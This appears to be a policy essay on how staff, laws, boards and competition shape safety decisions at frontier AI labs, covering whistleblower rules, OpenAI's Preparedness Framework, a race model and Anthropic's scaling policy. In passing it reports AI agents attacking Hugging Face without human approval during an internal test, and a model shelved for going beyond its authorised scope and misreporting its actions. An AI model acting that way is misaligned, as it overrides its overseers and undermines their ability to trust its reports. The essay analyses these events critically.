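- The EU's Whistleblower Directive dates from 2019, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces the provision that extends it to breaches of the AI Act. Protection was due to begin on 2 August 2026. On that day the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, began enforcing the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).
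- The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), was still in committee in June 2026. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows that only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it. Outside Congress, 22 groups have signed a letter of support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

California's SB 53 divides AI lab employees into two tiers of whistleblower protection, as Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* explains. Any employee is protected when reporting that a lab has violated SB 53. Only a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", is protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises this definition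 as too narrow. An engineer may also have to guess whether it covers them before speaking up. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the definition unclear, since it might include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team.

SB 53 also leaves out contractors, whom labs often use to test models. The federal bill would cover them, along with former workers. But Gitau and colleagues think it would not cover staff of outside organisations who test a lab's models without being employed or paid by the lab. It might exclude METR's investigators at OpenAI, who took no payment, and some of the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes.

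EU law protects the widest range of people. Koivula and Koch list suppliers, job applicants, volunteers and shareholders among them, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. But the protection applies only if EU law governs the working relationship, so an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract would normally not be covered.

Under SB 53, an employee can report that a large developer has broken its own published safety framework or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A covered employee can also report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also do one of the things on a short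 list, which FindLaw reproduces in part, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

The federal bill has no such threshold. It covers violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about responding, because a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could point to almost any response as a defence. The deletion seems sensible, since an engineer may know that a test went badly without knowing what the leadership did next.

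In the EU, people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act and attempts to get round it. They are protected even if they are mistaken, as long as they had reasonable cause for their belief. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model would qualify. This could matter a lot because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

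SB 53 protects covered employees who report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. This meets part of the "Right to Warn" request, though LawAI warns that companies will probably be able to work out who sent a report. The federal bill would also protect reports to any member of Congress.

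In the EU, staff can report to their employer, a public authority, or both at once. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is a secure channel for sending reports to the AI Office. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office has promised to say within 14 working days whether a case falls within its powers and to report on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

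Only EU law expressly protects people who go to the press or the public. It protects them if an earlier report brought no adequate action, if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or if they have good reason to fear retaliation or collusion by the authorities. Tech Policy Press describes SB 53 as protecting employees who warn the public, but the statute as printed by FindLaw does not list the public among the permitted recipients, so it would not clearly protect a post on X like Coxon's.

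If a covered employee in California sends a report to the attorney general and the lab then dismisses her, she can sue for retaliation. She has to show that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Meanwhile, she can ask the court for a temporary order against the lab, and any such order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court can also make the lab pay her legal fees. The state can fine the lab at most $10,000 per violation, which would hardly deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

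Under the U.S. Senate bill, a whistleblower would complain first to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages, including legal costs. The EU also makes the employer prove that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report, and provides for reinstatement and full back pay.

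The federal bill is still weak on equity, because courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues suggest that a remedy without equity might cover only 20 to 30% of the real loss. But if about half of someone's pay is salary, doubling the salary would roughly replace a year's total pay. The estimate therefore seems right mainly for people whose earlier share grants have risen a lot in value, often the senior staff who know the most.

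SB 53 is stronger than the federal bill on secrecy agreements because it forbids developers from even making a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The federal bill would stop companies from using a contract to take away a whistleblower's rights, but they could still write intimidating clauses, and staff who didn't know the clauses were unenforceable might stay silent. Gitau and colleagues propose copying a rule from US securities law that forbids companies from impeding reports.

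### Dangerous but legal

Coxon's main complaint was that the labs are racing, which is legal. It is also legal to train a model that nobody fully understands, or to give safety researchers less computing power than they want. Staff who object to such decisions may be right about the danger but have no violation to report.

Publishing a promise can change which employees can report a problem and on what grounds. If a large developer put the promise about authorised tasks into its safety framework and then broke it, any of its employees in California could report the breach as a violation of SB 53. If the promise appeared only in a chief executive's essay, an employee would probably have to argue that the promise was a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If the company had never made the promise, only a covered employee could report the danger, and only if it looked large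 enough.

That would have been difficult in May 2026, when OpenAI's staff first saw an agent using a message board. The agent's use of the board broke no obvious law, and few people would have risked their jobs on a claim that it threatened 50 lives or a billion dollars. By mid-July, agents had carried out a cyberattack without human approval, so a covered employee would have had a better case, even though the damage was small.

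A protected report may still achieve little. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Gitau and colleagues would therefore let staff go public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. They acknowledge this would be new in the United States. It would also bring some false alarms and might expose technical secrets, but the EU's conditions are a reasonable starting point for limiting both.

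### Unelected staff

The most obvious objection to giving staff more power is that nobody elected them. Staff who block a military contract may be obstructing the policy of an elected government. Staff are also self-selected. Nearly half of those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" worked at Anthropic, a company that attracts people who worry about AI, and thezvi noted that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

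One reply is that nobody elected the labs' executives either. A better one is that much of what staff do, such as petitioning a government or disclosing information to a regulator, leaves the decision to other people. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, wrote that the pace of AI should be a democratic decision, and that such decisions are impossible if the public and policymakers lack information.

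The objection is stronger against a collective refusal to work, which can impose the staff's view on everyone else. But each employee is only declining to do something they think is wrong, and the company can still hire people who disagree. Disclosure is easier to defend, because a regulator with access to the company's records can check the whistleblower's claims before acting.

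## Safety rules and decision-making inside a company

An engineer who is worried about a model will usually tell a manager long before she thinks of telling a regulator. What happens next depends on the company's rules and on who can set them aside. Frontier labs have put many of these rules into safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a useful example because in 2026 the company had to apply the framework's strictest level for the first time. OpenAI published the version discussed here in April 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

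### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's framework tracks the three abilities the company considers most dangerous: hacking, AI self-improvement, and helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Each could lead to what the company calls severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That threshold is far higher than the one in California's SB 53, which starts at about 50 casualties. The framework does not cover surveillance or job losses, which worry many developers.

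Each ability has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI says a Critical model in hacking, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The company then tests each model. OpenAI notes that it can now sometimes improve a model without a major new training run, so it relies partly on automated tests that it can repeat often. The results can be ambiguous. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. Before it was certain, it expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*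 (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that label.

A model that crosses the High threshold needs safeguards before release. One that crosses the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. For Astra, this meant isolating many of the systems that ran the model and monitoring every use of it with tools. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is too high because OpenAI does not monitor everything that runs on its computers.

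Finally, OpenAI has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and can recommend approving the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. The company's top leadership can accept or reject this advice. A committee of the board oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it. Nobody outside the company has a vote, including the embedded evaluators whom OpenAI began to admit in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

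The framework slowed GPT-6 Astra down, but OpenAI still released the model in September, less than two months after its first warning. In practice, "Critical" meant some weeks of extra work rather than an indefinite stop. That is acceptable if the safeguards were adequate, which OpenAI judged for itself.

The promise about authorised tasks is hard to fit into this framework, because the thresholds concern what a model is able to do and the promise concerns what it tends to do. A model of any ability can stay within its task or go outside it. OpenAI treats good behaviour mainly as one of the safeguards that a dangerous model needs. After the July attack it acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which is fairly close to the promise. But the requirement has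 no numerical pass mark, so an engineer who thought the evidence too weak could not point to a score that the model had missed.

OpenAI's rules also let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a clause that Fortune (2025) reports has drawn criticism. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Still, the company would be revising its own promise, much as Anthropic did when it weakened its framework in 2026.

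In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet California and EU law. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. An employee who wants legal protection for reporting a broken promise may therefore need to check which document contains that promise.

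### Who can overrule the chief executive

The chief executive has the final say from day to day, so it matters a great deal who can dismiss them. In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. Shareholders who invested for the returns may not want directors who keep a profitable model off the market.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Courts give directors wide latitude in striking that balance, and only shareholders can sue over it. This legal form lets a board hold back a dangerous model but would rarely force it to.

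Each company has therefore added a stronger safeguard. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later built a business under it. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has owned only about a quarter of the business, but it appoints all the directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained further terms before they allowed the restructuring. On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a release that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow.

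This is a remarkable power on paper. Its main weakness is that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so they would often be overruling themselves. The mission they are supposed to protect can also change. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company dropped "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured.

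Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust was to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Its special class of shares lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees cannot veto a model. They can elect directors who would, or who would replace a chief executive who ignored them, but this takes time. Under the original terms, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe for an experimental structure, which is reasonable, but it means the trust's independence from shareholders partly depends on their not using this power.

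### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors have used this kind of power once. On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were entitled to do this, and no shareholder could outvote them. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The company announced Altman's return less than a week after his dismissal. Three of the four directors who voted against him left the board.

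People still disagree about how much safety had to do with the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman. Fortune (2025) attributes the dismissal to concerns about Altman's leadership and communication with the board, particularly on AI safety. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, describes about seventy pages of material that Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, compiled for fellow directors. In his memos, Sutskever alleged that Altman had deceived executives and directors about internal safety protocols. But WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that a breakdown of trust led to the dismissal, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development.

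This case is a better example of how little power the legal right to dismiss someone can give a board than of a board trying to stop a dangerous model. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they did not control the staff, the money or the computing power, and Microsoft was ready to supply money and computing power to whoever left. Staff also had a financial reason to want stability, because they would soon be able to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. The directors gave hardly any explanation for the dismissal. If they had been able to point to a failed safety test, they might have kept more of the staff on their side, and that would be more likely now that so many of the staff have signed a statement on pacing.

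The OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem. Both rely on the power to choose directors, and a new board can't train or safeguard a model if everyone who knows how has left.

Selling shares to the public adds another group with a claim on the company. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. OpenAI has delayed its own offering. The delay shows little, since companies put off share offerings for many reasons and OpenAI's existing investors also want a return.

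Anthropic's new shareholders may punish any decision that slows growth for a quarter. Their votes matter less than usual if the trust elects most of the board, but a falling share price would still make it harder to raise money and keep staff. Going public may also help a little, because a listed company that misleads investors about its safety practices can face lawsuits under securities law. Delaware also makes it easier to sue a listed public benefit corporation over the balance its directors have struck. Shareholders who sue a private one must own at least 2% of its shares, while those who sue a listed one need only 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a company worth more than a trillion dollars, 2% would be more than $20 billion, but a pension fund that cared about safety could afford the $2 million stake.

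### Two warnings at OpenAI

Most safety decisions never reach a board. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times report of 29 September, describes an apparent example. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

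This makes the July attack look worse for OpenAI than its own account does. OpenAI said its leaders had missed the warning signs. If the Times is right, some executives had already heard that monitoring was inadequate and had put the schedule first. The newspaper saw the emails, which is good evidence that the exchange took place. But they were about monitoring in general, and it is hard to know whether acting on them would have caught these particular agents.

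A Chinese summary of the same report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), adds that, according to staff, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most day-to-day security decisions, and Altman is not deeply involved. A spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them. The warning reached people with the power to act on it, so those channels do not seem to have been the problem here. On this account, an executive only had to answer an email, and no one needed to overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

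The day before that report appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to power ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than the previous one on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model tended to go beyond what it was asked to do without asking for further directions. The two faults are worse in combination, because a user can correct an agent that oversteps only if it discloses what it did.

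The second concern probably succeeded partly because of timing. By September the company had been through two months of bad publicity, and its chief executive had just endorsed a slower pace. But the concerns also differed in kind. The researchers who tested GPT-6.1 had two scores and an obvious standard to compare them with, since few people would want a new model to be less honest than the old one. The decision about whether to launch also gave them a natural time to raise the results. The employees who wrote the emails had no failed test to point to, and they were asking for something that did not yet exist and would take time.

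Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The emails support this view. OpenAI reached opposite decisions within a year, and outsiders learned of the earlier one only because somebody talked to a newspaper.

### What ethics work is like from day to day

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a Stanford-led study by Ali, Christin and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. They described companies that had published principles but built their routines around launching products. Managers judged teams by metrics that rarely captured the harms a company had prevented. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on, so they often had to persuade a new team to listen to them. Raising an issue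 was also a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

The study is based on 25 interviews, so it can describe these problems but can't measure how common they are. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues is more useful on that point. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed research with people working in industry, published between 2018 and August 2025. Of the 161 papers, 106 were interview studies, with an average of 27 participants.

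More than 120 of the papers reported that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Ethics teams were understaffed and often had to meet product teams' deadlines, which left time only for superficial tests. Leaders frequently resisted staff proposals that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups found it even harder to support the work. Some staff eventually moved to projects with better resources.

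The review counts papers rather than companies, and people who agree to an interview about ethics may be unusually frustrated. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, though their findings are unflattering to the industry. A bigger limitation is that most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places researchers still need to study. The answer OpenAI's executives reportedly gave to the two emails is consistent with the review's findings, but one exchange is weak evidence that those findings apply to frontier labs.

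The little research on OpenAI concerns its language. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo counted words in 424 articles from the company's website. Only 16 articles mentioned ethics in any form, usually in passing, while "safe" and related words appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. These counts are weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves, since a company can protect people without using the word "ethics". But the emphasis on safety does match the narrow scope of the Preparedness Framework, and an employee with an objection about fairness or jobs may find that no procedure covers it.

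Frontier labs also reorganise, and outsiders struggle to interpret the changes. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, as the company prepared for a share offering. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team. It said that the leaders for each kind of risk all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). That arrangement could give safety staff a stronger voice, because one senior person speaks for them all, or a weaker one, if experts inside larger teams start working to those teams' deadlines. A month later Jain publicly explained why GPT-6.1 would not be released, which is mild evidence that the arrangement gave safety staff a stronger voice.

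### When a concern changes a product

The review suggests that staff have more influence when the safety check is part of the normal path to release. Deng and colleagues recommend building it into launch gates, where a product needs approval to proceed, and warn against leaving it until just before release. They also want companies to name a responsible person with real authority over the decision and explain how staff can escalate concerns. Committees alone are much less effective; some companies have set up boards to review their algorithms, but these are still rare and often lack authority or resources.

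Staff in several studies also won support by appealing to something the rest of the company already respected, such as a law (even one not yet in force) or customers who were asking for the same thing. At some companies, good documentation of how models perform now counts towards employees' performance targets, which partly solves the problem of invisible work that the Stanford interviewees described. But a company may produce the documents and change nothing else. Legal scholars saw this happen after American anti-discrimination law led companies to build up their personnel departments, and Deng and colleagues see signs of it in AI.

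These recommendations are sensible, but they are based largely on what practitioners said would help. Few researchers have compared companies that adopted them with companies that did not. The two episodes at OpenAI fit the pattern, and GPT-6.1 had nearly everything on the list. OpenAI has since extended its checks to earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

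A lab that wanted to keep the promise about authorised tasks could borrow from this. Before each large training run, it would write down which tests the current model must pass and with what score. It would name someone who could stop the run and whose pay did not depend on the launch date, and it would record the reasons whenever a more senior person overruled them. The lab could do all this without a new law or a rival's cooperation. These rules would have made the reply to the two emails harder to send, because an executive would have had to sign an exception.

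It would still depend on people being willing to speak. In October 2026 three former employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, alleged that OpenAI had dismissed them on pretexts, as punishment for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, and the former employees' colleagues probably can't either. Some of those colleagues may decide it is safer to keep future concerns to themselves.

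## Why competition wears down one company's restraint

OpenAI's executives reportedly told two worried employees that testing had to go as fast as possible so that AI models could be released on time. A launch date matters more when a rival might launch first. Competition can therefore make a company less cautious even if its leaders still believe in caution. A fairly simple model shows how.

### A model of the race

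*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first true AI. It assumes this AI would be very powerful, so every team badly wants to be first.

In the model, each of n teams has an ability, c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

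A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would by going from the lowest ability to the highest.

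Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and all teams have settled on the same safety level, s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its score rises as much as it would with ε of extra ability. A team with no ability never wins and a team with ability μ always does, so on average each unit of ability adds 1/μ to the chance of winning. The cut therefore adds ε/μ to the team's chance of winning. Winning is worth s to the team, while a rival's win is worth only s(1 − e), a difference of se. So the team gains ε × se/μ from the cut.

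The cut also has a cost. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Cutting stops paying when the gain equals the cost, se/μ = 1/n, and that gives

s = μ/(ne)

or s = 1 if μ/(ne) is more than 1. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. It describes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

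When the range of team capabilities (μ) and the enmity between teams (e) both equal 1, two competing teams each choose a safety level (s) of 0.5, while five teams each choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.25, two teams choose full safety and five choose 0.8.

These safety cuts don't improve either team's chance of winning, because both teams make the same cut and each still wins half the time. But half of those wins now end in disaster. With μ and e at 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 under full safety.

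Safety can also fall gradually, without either team deciding to be reckless. If both teams start at full safety and one recalculates, its best choice is about 0.82. Its rival's best reply is about 0.70, and further replies fall to 0.62, 0.57 and on towards 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens if one of the two teams always stays at full safety, but the answer follows from their rules. If the rival doesn't believe the careful team and keeps its own safety level at 0.5, the careful team's chance of winning falls from one in two to one in eight, while the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the rival does believe it, its best response is to raise its level to 0.82. The careful team then wins a third of the time, the chance of disaster falls to about 12%, and both teams do better than if both had chosen 0.5.

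So a unilateral promise can do a lot of good in this model if the rival believes it. The rival has some reason to doubt it, because once it has settled at a safety level of 0.82, the careful team would gain by quietly cutting its own to 0.70.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about ability. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

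| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 20% | 58% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When every team knows every team's abilities, the strongest can be careful if it is far ahead, but has to cut corners if the next team is close.

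Frontier labs are somewhere between the last two columns, since they can test each other's released models but can't see the ones still in training. They needn't keep everything secret, because the damaging knowledge in the model is about ability. Knowing that a rival will be careful is what brought the risk down to 12% in the example above. An outside evaluator could therefore do the most good by reporting how careful a lab is without revealing how advanced its next model is, though in practice the two would be hard to separate.

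### What the model leaves out

The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams would differ in their enmity toward one another and would have only a rough idea of each other's abilities.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead rather than a race with a finish line. Being first is also not always an advantage, because a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If being first brings little advantage, labs have less reason to cut back on safety.

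In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any developer had won. The model also leaves out the customers, courts and regulators that can punish carelessness. Askell and colleagues think such outside pressure is the most likely reason drug companies, which also profit from getting to market early, have not raced to the bottom on safety.

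The directions of these effects are more believable than the numbers. The race becomes more dangerous with more enmity between teams, bigger rewards for cutting corners and, usually, more teams. But extra teams make it safer when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

### Would a lab hold back if it were sure of the others?

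Axios described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. It could instead be an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each lab would hold back if it were sure the others would too. The numbers below show how much one lab likes each outcome in the two games.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This lab races, its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
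| Both labs race | 1 | 1 |
| This lab holds back, its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing whether or not its rival does, so proof that the rival has slowed down won't persuade it to hold back, and some penalty for racing is needed. In the assurance game, a lab that is sure its rival will hold back prefers to hold back too. If p is the probability it assigns to the rival holding back, its expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back when p is above one half. Verification that raises p above that level could solve the problem without a penalty.

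The labs' statements describe an assurance game, but they are weak evidence that the labs are in one. Anthropic has written that it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI has promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would have strong reason to make the same kind of statements, because it would most like its rivals to slow down while it does not.

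How much competition wears down a company's restraint may depend partly on how much the labs' leaders mind losing to each other. In the race model with two teams, μ = 1 and enmity at 1, a team that is certain its rival will be fully safe still cuts its own safety to 0.82, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If enmity is 0.25 instead, the team stays fully safe.

Repetition can also change the labs' incentives. Askell and colleagues note that a prisoner's dilemma played many times can come to resemble a stag hunt, because a player who cheats in one round can expect retaliation in the next. Labs have so far competed again with each new generation of models. But if recursive self-improvement made AI progress very rapid, the race might be more like a game played once, which could weaken the labs' reasons to cooperate just when cooperation mattered most.

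### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper. By cooperation they mean that each company keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, while still competing in other ways. They argue that a company is more likely to do this when:

- it is confident that the others will do the same (high trust);
- it gains a lot if everyone cooperates (shared upside);
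- it loses little if it cooperates and the others don't (low exposure);
- it gains little by cheating while the others cooperate (low advantage);
- it loses a lot if nobody cooperates (shared downside).

Small changes in these conditions can matter in an assurance game. If the payoff for holding back alone rises from 0 to 0.5 in the example above, the lab needs to be only one-third sure that its rival will hold back, instead of one-half. The same change makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing still has the higher payoff whatever the rival does.

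The summer of 2026 probably made the shared downside clearer to the labs, since they had all reported some kind of security incident. Exposure was the harder condition to meet, especially while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. US labs also worry about handing the lead to China. Close competition increases the advantage of cheating, because saving a few weeks can change which lab is ahead.

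In 2018 OpenAI made a promise that dealt with several of these conditions. It committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. In the race model, that would reduce enmity to zero. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's values were good enough, and it is hard to imagine any of today's labs saying that its closest competitor's values were.

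### Promises that depend on rivals

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic unilaterally promised not to start training any model without first ensuring adequate safeguards, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, with the unanimous approval of Amodei and the board. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reports.

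The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose between the promise and its position in the field.

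Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition when it announced the revision. It wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the US government had been slow to act on safety. It also feared that no company could achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers. But a lab that can't build a safeguard can still stop training, as the old pledge implied Anthropic would. Stopping looked pointless to Anthropic largely because it expected others to continue.

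Anthropic still promises some things regardless of what its rivals do, such as to maintain its existing protections against misuse of its models to make biological weapons and to publish regular reports on the risks its models pose. But its firmest promises to delay a model now depend on competitors' actions. These promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost or whose use in research has helped double the pace of AI progress.

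If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay will last only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the risk, it will delay as needed to match them.

This is the logic of an assurance game, but it leaves out what is probably the most likely situation, in which rivals are close behind and Anthropic can't tell how careful they are. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Being sure of *all* competitors is also hard. If Anthropic were 80% sure of each of four rivals, and their decisions were independent, it would be only 41% sure of all four.

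*Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, a newsletter article, treats the revision as part of a race to the bottom and argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lack a robust commitment not to release AI they judge highly dangerous. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers public goals that the company aspires to meet. thezvi writes largely about trust, including how far Anthropic broke promises.

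Karnofsky could be right that Anthropic wrote some of its old rules too early, before anyone knew how to test for the abilities they covered. But the race model suggests that trust is the larger issue, because a unilateral promise makes rivals act more safely only if they believe it. After February, they had less reason to believe the next one.

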